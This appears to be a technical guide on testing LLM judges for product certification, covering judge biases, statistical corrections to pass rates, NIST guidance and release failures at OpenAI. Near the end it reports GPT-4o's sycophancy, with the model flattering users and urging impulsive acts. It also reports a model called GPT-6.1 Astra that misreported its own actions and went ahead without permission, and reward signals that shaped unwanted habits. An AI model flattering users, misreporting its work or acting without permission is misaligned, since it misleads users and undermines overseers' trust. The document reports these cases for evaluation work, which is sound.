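People can review every altered copy before the judge grades it, and accept, edit or reject it. For the three benchmarks without agents, the reviewers accepted the copies without edits. But they had to edit 14 of the 16 agent records that were supposed to contain violations, mainly because of the safety restrictions of GPT-4o, the model making the changes. A company that skipped this review could blame its judge for missing violations that were never there. A paraphrase can also change the meaning,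 for example if "within two years" becomes "for a couple of years".

### What four judges got right

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. FORTRESS and HarmBench test whether a model helps with harmful requests, and the judges mostly give yes-or-no verdicts. PERSUADE consists of school pupils' essays, which the judges grade from 1 to 6. The table shows the share of verdicts that were as expected, averaged over the four judges.

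| Change to the output | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated) | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Blank lines | 72.5% | 61.7% | 35.0% |
| Extra spaces | 82.5% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Indentation | 80.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Reworded | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter | 72.5% | not reported | 47.5% |
| Verdict reversed | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |

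No judge was reliable throughout. Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout generally caused more problems than changes in wording, with FORTRESS as the exception. The first row weakens that conclusion, because the judges scored only 37.5% on unchanged essays. Most of the errors in that column therefore cannot come from layout. The judges did better with extra spaces, which is hard to explain as anything but chance. The essay scores also count a grade one point off as a complete miss. On the altered essays, the judges' average distance from the expected grade ranged from 0.4 to 1.7 points.

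The FORTRESS results give clearer grounds for concern. Judges scored 83% on unchanged outputs, 58% on reworded ones, and 50%, no better than chance, when the rewrite should have reversed the verdict. The last figure matters most for a certificate, because a judge that doesn't change its verdict when a good answer is made bad will pass bad products.

Each test used only ten outputs, although HarmBench's scores are multiples of 1/15, which suggests it used 15. If a judge gets five out of ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 24% to 76%. The study shows that such tests can expose weaknesses, but it is too small to rank the judges.

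The agent test used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, with 16 records of each kind. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5, which had often given a score that didn't match its written reasoning.

| Judge | Violations caught, out of 16 | Acceptable records wrongly failed, out of 16 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1 | 90.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 1 | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 81.3% |
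| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 4 | 81.3% |
| Best three together | 14 | 1 | 90.6% |

Claude and Gemini were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Claude missed five violations, which would be a serious problem for a hard gate, while Gemini mostly raised false alarms. With 16 records, though, the difference between catching 11 and catching 14 could easily be chance. Llama did as well as any judge here, and across all four benchmarks it cost about a twentieth as much as Claude or GPT-4o per point of accuracy, so a more expensive judge isn't necessarily better.

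Newer models have since replaced most of these judges, so a company would do better to run the tests on its own judge and its own product's outputs, and to compare each result with the repeat test. If the shop's judge changes its verdict on 9 of 200 replies when it grades the same text twice, and on 31 when someone adds blank lines, the added lines probably account for about 22 of the 31 changes. Text in a graded output can also sway a judge, so the tests should cover that.

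### Longer answers

The best-known correction for a length preference comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that scores a model by how often a GPT-4 judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed baseline model on 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that developers could easily raise this win rate by asking the model for more detail. The baseline model by definition scored 50% against itself, but it scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

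They removed the effect with a regression, a statistical model that splits the judge's preference into parts:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The "model" part is the judge's general preference for this model's answers, "length" depends on how much longer those answers are than the baseline's, and "instruction" accounts for differences in task difficulty. After fitting the regression to the judge's past verdicts, the researchers set the length part to zero and recalculated the win rate. If the model part is 0.4, the length part 0.8 and the instruction part zero, the original win rate is logistic(1.2), or 77%. Without the length part, it is logistic(0.4), or 60%.

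After the correction, the baseline model's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers climbed 20 places. Dubois and colleagues also had to guard against a new trick, in which a developer truncates bad answers so that the regression attributes their low scores to length.

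Longer answers sometimes win because they contain more useful detail, and the regression removes that advantage too. A tester with human labels can do better by checking whether the judge passes longer replies more often than shorter ones that people graded the same.

Recent studies differ on how strongly judges still prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference on MT-Bench, where the correlation between extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) found a correlation of about 0.25 when four judges compared summaries of news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the time, although the winner was only about 14 words longer on average. When the models had to keep every summary to about a tenth of the article's length, the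 longer one won 57% of the time.

GPT-4o mini and gpt-oss-120b were judges in both studies, so the difference seems to come more from the task than from the judge. Some of the 74% may be justified, since a longer summary has room for more facts and nobody checked which summaries people preferred. A company can't assume from a published result that its judge has no length preference on its own product.

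### The answer shown first

Order matters when a judge compares two answers, such as those from the old and new versions of the shop's assistant. Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how far the share of choices for one position was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (12.5 points) had a repeat reliability above 0.95, so rerunning the same comparisons would not have revealed their position bias.

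A judge's average position bias can be close to zero even when order often changes its verdicts, because opposite errors cancel out. In one of the two layouts that Zarei and colleagues tried, gpt-oss-120b chose whichever summary came first in 11.3% of pairs and whichever came second in 12.3%. Its average bias was therefore small, but swapping the order changed the winner in almost a quarter of pairs. Across their judges and layouts, the share of pairs where the winner changed ranged from 24% to 53%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives a range of 25% to 76% for three small judges.

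Random indecision can't explain the highest rates at which judges change their choice when the two answers swap order. If a judge picks the better answer with probability p each time, it picks different winners in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 2 changed its choice in 78.8% of pairs. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would produce about the same figure.

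Judges don't always favour the first position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both answer orders 795 times, and in 794 of those cases it chose the second. Zarei and colleagues found that judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the bias.

### Judges from the same model family

Family bias is hard to measure because a judge may give higher scores to answers from its own model family simply because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this point about judges that grade their own answers, and proposes comparing their scores with trusted reference judgements. Awuni and colleagues dealt with the problem by comparing different judges on the same answers. They used four families of open models, each of which judged answers from all four.

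The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, and the other three judges gave them 54.4%. For Yi, the weakest family, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, so the advantage was 7.6 points in both cases. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have suggested a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were better overall. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it remained after adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers.

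Judges could also predict their own family's text more easily, word by word. This accounted statistically for much of the effect, but that doesn't prove familiarity is the cause.

These were older open models comparing pairs of answers, whereas a certificate usually rests on pass or fail verdicts. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested such verdicts on criteria that a program could check, so the correct verdict was known. They counted how often the judge marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it. On programming problems, GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often with its own outputs as with those of unrelated models, and 12 times as often with those of a closely related model. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on these problems, at 97%, so the large ratios probably describe fairly rare errors. Its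 own failures may also be harder to spot, but the ratio stayed well above 1 in most comparisons that allowed for difficulty.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did. This self-preference was stronger on criteria that deduct points and on those about emergency referrals, which are among the most important for a medical product to get right.

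Some judges do not favour their own outputs. On HealthBench, the Llama judges were stricter with their own outputs than with others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear preference. According to *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while weaker Claude models hardly did. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of replies about child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to call a reply unacceptable if it came from their own model family.

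In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot report, PwC remarked that it had seen no family bias. That may be true of the judges and products it has tested, and pass or fail checks like those it ran for Standard Chartered are less prone to the bias than comparisons. But an effect of this size is hard to notice without looking for it. If a related judge wrongly passes 15% of bad outputs and an unrelated one 10%, then in a sample with 20 bad outputs the related judge would make only one more mistake, three rather than two. PwC describes no comparison between related and unrelated judges on the same outputs, so its remark is much weaker evidence than the controlled studies. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from another family, or to show with human labels that the related judge is no more lenient.

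### Swapping, pass or fail, and reference answers

Swapping the order of the answers and counting contradictory verdicts as ties stops a judge that only follows position from favouring either side, but it also discards evidence. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the winner changed in 55.4% of comparisons, so more than half of the results could not be used to tell which answer was better.

Letting judges answer "equal", with no other change, made their choices less consistent in six of the eight set-ups that Zarei and colleagues tried. When judges graded four criteria separately, letting them answer "equal" and requiring a written analysis first together cut inconsistency by 44% to 65%. But the judges then called the summaries equal in both orders more than half the time, and picked the same winner in both orders in at most 29% of comparisons. A judge that always answered "equal" would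 be perfectly consistent, so the report should also include how often the judge picked a winner.

Pass or fail verdicts avoid bias from the order in which answers are shown. However, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that when judges score on a scale, some favour a score because of its position in the list of options. Shuffling the list removes that preference, but it improved agreement with people only when the judge was strongly biased.

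Average scores in the harness were 60% to 79% on the two yes-or-no benchmarks and 37% to 53% on the essays, but part of that gap is due to chance. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no verdicts right and only a sixth of grades from 1 to 6. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, gives about 21% to 58% for the yes-or-no benchmarks and 25% to 44% for the essays. Pass or fail is still the better choice for a certificate, mainly because the certificate has to state a pass rate and people can check each verdict.

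A reference answer should help most with reversed facts. If the judge has a note that the 30 days have passed, it only needs to compare the reply with that note. PwC mentions adding correct answers or examples to a judge's instructions. The shop can measure the benefit by having the judge grade the reversed replies with and without the note. It also has to keep the notes up to date, or the judge will grade replies against an outdated returns policy.

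### When several judges make the same mistake

If three judges each miss 20% of bad replies and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses only 10.4%. If they all miss the same replies, the vote still misses 20% and costs three times as much as using one judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. 100 people had labelled each item.

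The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. Applying the formula for repeated runs of the same prompt to judges instead of runs shows that the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

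When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But a separate test with clear right answers gave a similar number of effective votes.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%, and on three other test sets the best judge beat the panel. But the average judge scored only about 67.5% on the first set, so a panel offers some protection to a company that doesn't know which judge is best. A panel also helps reduce biases that the judges don't share. In the programming test by Pombal and colleagues, a panel of five reduced GPT-5's advantage from 20 times to about 4 times.

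Judges are likely to make the same mistakes when the problem lies outside them, such as an ambiguous criterion, an outdated reference answer or a rubric that omits the dose. Adding more judges won't fix these problems. Testers can find shared mistakes only by having people grade some of the outputs, including ones that every judge passed.

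## Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors: a worked decision

When people have graded some of the outputs that a judge also graded, a tester can use their labels both to find the judge's mistakes and to estimate the pass rate that people would have given the product if they had graded every output.

Suppose the pass mark for the kitchen shop's assistant is 95%. A judge grades 2,000 replies to randomly selected customer questions and passes 1,900, or exactly 95%. The judge's true-pass rate is 0.99, but its true-fail rate is 0.60, so it passes four in ten bad replies.

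### From the measured rate to the true one

Let p be the measured pass rate, θ (theta) the true pass rate, t the judge's true-pass rate and f its true-fail rate. The replies that the judge passes are the good ones it recognises and the bad ones it misses:

p = θt + (1 − θ)(1 − f)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(t + f − 1) + (1 − f), and therefore:

θ = (p + f − 1) / (t + f − 1)

For the shop, θ = (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.59, or 93.2%. The assistant fails. In numbers of replies, the result looks like this:

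| | Good replies | Bad replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 1,846 | 54 | 1,900 |
| Judge fails | 19 | 81 | 100 |
| Total | 1,865 | 135 | 2,000 |

The judge's two kinds of mistake partly cancel out, but it wrongly passed 35 more replies than it wrongly failed. This makes the assistant's measured pass rate almost 2 percentage points too high.

If the true-pass rate were 0.97 instead, θ would be 0.55 / 0.57, or 96.5%, and the assistant would pass. About 58 of the 100 failures the judge reported would then be false alarms. The next table gives the corrected pass rate for other combinations, all at a measured rate of 95%.

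| | f = 0.50 | f = 0.60 | f = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.99 | 91.8% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| t = 0.98 | 93.8% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| t = 0.97 | 95.7% | 96.5% | 97.4% |

One percentage point of true-pass rate matters about as much as 10 to 20 points of true-fail rate, because the assistant gives far more good replies than bad ones.

The formula comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the formula for correcting it. Lee and colleagues recommended it for AI judges in November 2025.

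*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has since applied this correction to real data. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs taken from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that the rates were the same throughout.

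A tester can also adjust the pass mark instead of the score, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does with failure rates. The shop's judge would give a product with a true pass rate of exactly 95% a score of 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 96.05%, so that becomes the pass mark. The assistant's measured 95% is below it. If t were 0.97 instead of 0.99, the mark would be 94.15%, and the same score would be above it.

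### What 200 human labels can settle

The shop has to estimate t and f from a validation sample. Suppose reviewers grade a separate random sample of 200 replies. If the true pass rate is 93.2%, about 186 of those replies will be good and 14 will be bad. The estimate of f is then based on about 14 replies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 81%. The estimate of t is more precise, but the corrected pass rate is more sensitive to it. If the judge wrongly fails two of the 186 good replies, t is about 0.99, and if it wrongly fails six, t is about 0.97, so four verdicts could decide whether the assistant passes.

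Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate that combines these uncertainties:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t + f − 1)²

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad replies in the validation sample. For the shop:

| Source of uncertainty | Value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
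| The judge's 2,000 verdicts | 0.000024 | 16% |
| True-pass rate, from 186 good replies | 0.000046 | 31% |
| True-fail rate, from 14 bad replies | 0.000079 | 53% |
| Sum | 0.000149 | 100% |

Dividing the sum by 0.59² gives 0.00043. The standard error is the square root of this, about 2.1 points, and 1.96 standard errors either side of 93.2% gives an interval from 89.2% to 97.3%. Lee and colleagues recommend a small adjustment for samples with few replies of one kind, but it barely changes the interval here (88.9% to 97.3%), and the assistant could still be well below the pass mark or well above it.

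Running the judge on ten times as many replies would shrink the margin only from 4.1 points to 3.7, because most of the uncertainty comes from the validation sample.

The shop might even do better without the judge. If it just counted how many of the 200 replies the reviewers passed, the margin would be 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues explain that correction adds the uncertainty in t and f, and only an accurate judge adds enough information to make up for it. None of the seven judges they tested on users' votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which was easier to judge.

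When human labels are very scarce, a tester could add outside knowledge about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes assuming limits on the judge's error rates. The result depends on those limits. If the shop assumed that its judge caught at least 80% of bad replies when it really catches 60%, the corrected pass rate would be at least 94.9% instead of 93.2%.

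### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, gets more out of the same labels. It does not estimate t and f at all. It takes the judge's average on all the outputs and adds the average difference between people and judge on the validation sample:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict)

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Suppose the reviewers find 14 bad replies among the 200. The judge passed six of those and failed two of the 186 good ones. The reviewers therefore passed 93% of the sample and the judge passed 95%, so the average difference, reviewers minus judge, is −2 points. The estimate is 95% − 2 points, or 93%.

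The Rogan–Gladen formula also gives 93% here, because the judge happened to pass the same share of the sample as of the 2,000 replies. If the judge had passed 96% of the 2,000, prediction-powered inference would give 94.0% and Rogan–Gladen 94.8%. Rogan–Gladen divides by t + f − 1, which is 0.56 in this sample, so it multiplies any chance variation in the judge's pass rate by 1.8.

A tuned version, known as PPI++, also decides how much weight the judge deserves:

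estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Setting λ (lambda) to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The tester chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval. For the shop, that λ is about 0.7.

The table compares the methods for the shop, using the original error rates of 0.99 and 0.60. The last column gives the number of random labels needed to show that the assistant is below 95%, if the estimate stayed at 93.2% and the judge graded 2,000 other replies.

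| Method | 95% interval with 200 labels | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 89.2–97.3% | more than 5,000 |
| Human labels alone | 89.7–96.7% | about 770 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 90.4–96.0% | about 620 |
| Tuned version | 90.6–95.9% | about 480 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs so many labels because it magnifies the sampling error in the judge's 2,000 verdicts. Once magnified, that error alone gives a margin of 1.6 points, and the shop needs a total margin below 1.8. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the correction would need about 890 labels, which is more than human grading alone would need.

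*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches and proved that in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. It also showed that, without further assumptions, the tuned version is as precise as any method can be for pass or fail verdicts.

They then used 414 to 494 real votes on each of three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, and treated a random 10% as the validation sample. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

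- **Rogan–Gladen:** 76 to 96 percentage points.
- **Plain prediction-powered inference:** 35 to 44 points.
- **Tuned version:** 27 to 30 points.

An interval 76 points wide is useless, and even the tuned version did not show that the judges were worth having. By the ordinary formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone give an interval roughly 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, with t + f between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect.

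*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for a better judge, which is that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge's verdicts account for. For the shop's judge, R² is about 0.46, so it saves a little under half of the labels. This is worthwhile, but much less than one might expect from a judge with 2,000 verdicts and a true-pass rate of 99%.

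### Which replies people should grade

Because bad replies are rare, a team may want to send reviewers the replies that the judge failed. Suppose the reviewers grade all 100 of those and a random 190 of the 1,900 that the judge passed. They would find about 81 bad replies in the first group and 5 in the second.

The error rates can't be calculated directly from these 290 labels, because the sample contains every reply that the judge failed but only a tenth of those it passed. It therefore leaves out most of the bad replies that the judge passed. Calculated directly, the judge appears to have caught 81 of 86 bad replies, a true-fail rate of 94%, and to have passed 185 of 204 good ones, a true-pass rate of 91%. Putting those rates into the formula gives an impossible corrected pass rate of 105%.

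To fix this, the shop has to count each of the 190 replies as ten. The 5 missed failures then represent 50, and the true-fail rate is 81 / 131, or 62%. The shop can also skip the error rates and estimate the share of good replies directly, as (1,850 + 19) / 2,000, or 93.5%.

Even with the right weights, the extra labels on failed replies add little. Starting from 200 random labels and a margin of 2.7 points, the shop could spend another 90 in two ways:

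| The extra 90 labels | Margin |
|---|---|
| The remaining replies that the judge failed | 2.4 points |
| More random replies | 2.2 points |

Grading the failed replies gives a precise estimate of t but leaves uncertain how many bad replies the judge passed. The best split of 200 labels would be about 178 passed replies and 22 failed ones, which is close to what a random sample provides. A shop has good reason to read the failed replies first if it wants to find problems to repair rather than estimate the pass rate.

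*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) compares methods on fixed sets of outputs and reaches a similar practical conclusion. It recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the judge's scores and adding further correction only if it improves the result enough to justify the full cost.

Lee and colleagues suggest a different way to choose the labelled sample for the Rogan–Gladen formula. The tester first labels a small pilot, for example ten good and ten bad outputs, and uses the judge's error rates on it to decide how many of each kind to label. For the shop, their rule gives about 50 bad and 150 good replies, which would reduce the Rogan–Gladen margin from 4.1 points to 3.4. But finding 50 bad replies by random sampling would take about 740 labels. The shop could instead collect them from an earlier version of the assistant, provided the judge is equally good at spotting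 the new version's failures.

### Reusing labels for a new version

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage here because it allows the share of good outputs to differ between the validation sample and the test. Its formula requires the judge's error rate on good outputs and its error rate on bad outputs each to be the same in both. Prediction-powered inference requires the average difference between people's verdicts and the judge's to be the same in both, and that difference normally changes when the share of good outputs does.

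Suppose the shop keeps its validation sample and tests a worse version of the assistant, with a true pass rate of 80%. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge will pass 87.2% of the replies. Rogan–Gladen recovers the 80%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 1.8-point difference found in the validation sample and gives 85.4%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where only Rogan–Gladen stayed accurate as the share of good outputs changed.

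The advantage disappears if the judge treats the new version differently, as it may if the new version writes longer replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a severe example. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the public test MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
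|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting both models' pass rates with the same error rates made the comparison much worse, and the problem was not visible in the interval. The judge was much better at grading Qwen than Gemma, with t + f − 1 at 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The tuned method did rank the better model first, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

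Fiedler recommends reporting t, f and t + f − 1 with confidence intervals, along with any difference between the models being compared. In his maths example, the judge showed no clear difference between the same two models, but correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were almost level. A reassuring check on old labels is therefore not enough, and a certificate for a new version needs new labels from that version. Once the shop has those, it has little reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen.

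### When correction fails

**Error rates differ by topic.** Suppose the shop's judge catches 80% of bad replies about returns but only 20% of those about electrical safety, or 60% overall. The overall correction still works if the validation sample has the same mix of topics as the test, but the shop can't use the overall error rates to correct the pass rate for a single topic. If the assistant's true pass rate on safety questions is 85%, the judge will pass about 96% of its replies, and correcting with the overall error rates gives 95.2%. The assistant would then seem to meet the mark on the questions where a mistake is most dangerous. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for each group and then combining the corrected results, which requires enough labels in every group.

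**The human labels are unreliable.** If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of good replies as bad, the validation sample will appear to have about 17 or 18 bad replies instead of 14. The judge will have correctly passed the extra ones, so its true-fail rate will appear to be 47%, and the corrected pass rate will fall from 93.2% to 91.4%. Prediction-powered inference has the same problem, because both methods estimate the pass rate that the reviewers would give. More labels from the same reviewers would make the estimate more precise without removing the error. In safety and mental health, where grading depends on people's values as well as facts, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) still treats expert ratings as the standard for checking a judge. For such products, resolving the experts' disagreements may be a better use of money than running the judge on more outputs.

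**The judge is close to guessing.** If the judge passes 99% of good replies and catches only 5% of bad ones, t + f − 1 is 0.04 and the formula magnifies every error 25 times. For the shop's assistant, chance variation in the 2,000 verdicts would alone give a margin of error of about 12 points. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference avoids this by giving the judge almost no weight, but the shop would then be paying for a judge that adds almost nothing to the estimate.

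*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case from deployed agents, in which the judge reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. The correction formula also estimated zero defects, because it had no reported failures to scale up. For the shop's judge, a measured pass rate of 100% would give a corrected rate of 102%, which a tester would normally cap at 100%.

### What NIST's 2026 publications advise

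In early 2026, America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models and agents, which was open for comment until 31 March. The draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the test covered (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

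In July, a group of ten governments, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, built on the draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says evaluators should check an AI judge against people on a representative sample, and names prediction-powered inference as a way to improve reliability. It also says evaluators should tune their settings on different data from the data used for the final result. The same precaution applies to the judge's instructions and the 200 labels.

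The second NIST document, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all similar questions. If people graded the assistant's replies to all 2,000 questions, the shop would know how many of those replies were good, but its estimate for similar questions outside the test would still have a margin of about 1.1 points. Customers will ask new questions, so a certificate should use generalized accuracy, with its wider interval.

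Keller and colleagues also analysed 22 language models on three public tests with a statistical model that separates a system's ability from the difficulty of each question. This can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions. In *New Report*, a summary of the document, NIST asks evaluators to choose such a model explicitly and disclose the assumptions. The summary covers variation between questions and between repeated runs but not the judge's mistakes, so the shop would also have to allow for those.

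### Certifying on the lower end of the interval

With 200 labels, every method in the comparison gives the shop an interval from about 90% to above 95%. So the shop has shown neither that its assistant meets the pass mark nor that it misses it. A certificate is a claim that a product meets its requirements, so the certifier should issue one only if the lower end of the interval is at or above the pass mark.

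If the certifier looked only at the corrected estimate, the decision would depend heavily on luck. With the Rogan–Gladen formula and 200 labels, an assistant with a true pass rate of 93.2% would get an estimate of 95% or more about one time in five. If the lower end of the interval around the estimate had to reach 95%, the same assistant would qualify less than 1% of the time.

Good products with small validation samples will often fail this rule. Even with the tuned method, an assistant with a true pass rate of 97% would meet it only about half the time with 200 labels, but nearly nine times in ten with 500. A supplier confident in its product therefore has a reason to pay for more human grading. Under a rule based on the estimate alone, a supplier with a weaker product could benefit from a small, noisy sample.

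## Products that passed their tests and failed in use: GPT-4o and Claude

A certifier can vouch only for the version tested and the qualities measured, even if it requires the lower end of the interval to reach the pass mark. OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of changes that looked fine in testing but made their products worse. Both companies use test sets, hands-on checks by staff and early release to a small share of users, and the faults got past all three.

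### GPT-4o and the missing test for flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

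The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, also attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

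Before the release, the GPT-4o update generally did well on tests with fixed questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because the test results and user feedback were good, and it now calls that the wrong decision.

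No test in OpenAI's release process measured how often the model agreed with users when it should not have. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged this sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The kitchen shop could test for sycophancy by asking the kettle question neutrally and then again as "I'm still in time to return it, aren't I?" The answer should be the same both times.

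OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over problems with deception, false statements or personality, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. Previously, it had mostly used its tests for deception and false statements to track progress. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes.

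OpenAI has since withheld a model for this kind of reason, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Pearl's (2026) *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*.

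### When approval rewards the fault

Users in the trial preferred the worse version, and a larger trial would have given the same result. Suppose 1,000 customers ask the shop's assistant about returns, and 100 of them have missed the deadline. The old version tells those 100 the truth, and 30 of them give it a thumbs-up. A new version wrongly tells them they can still return their goods, and 90 give it a thumbs-up. If 90% of the other 900 customers approve of each version, overall approval rises from 84% to 90% while the share of correct replies falls by 10 points.

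Training on thumbs-up ratings makes this worse, because the trial then partly tests whether the model has learned to please users, when it should test whether pleasing them improved its answers.

A more comical fault had a similar cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Replies with that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as other replies. The habit also spread to replies without the personality.

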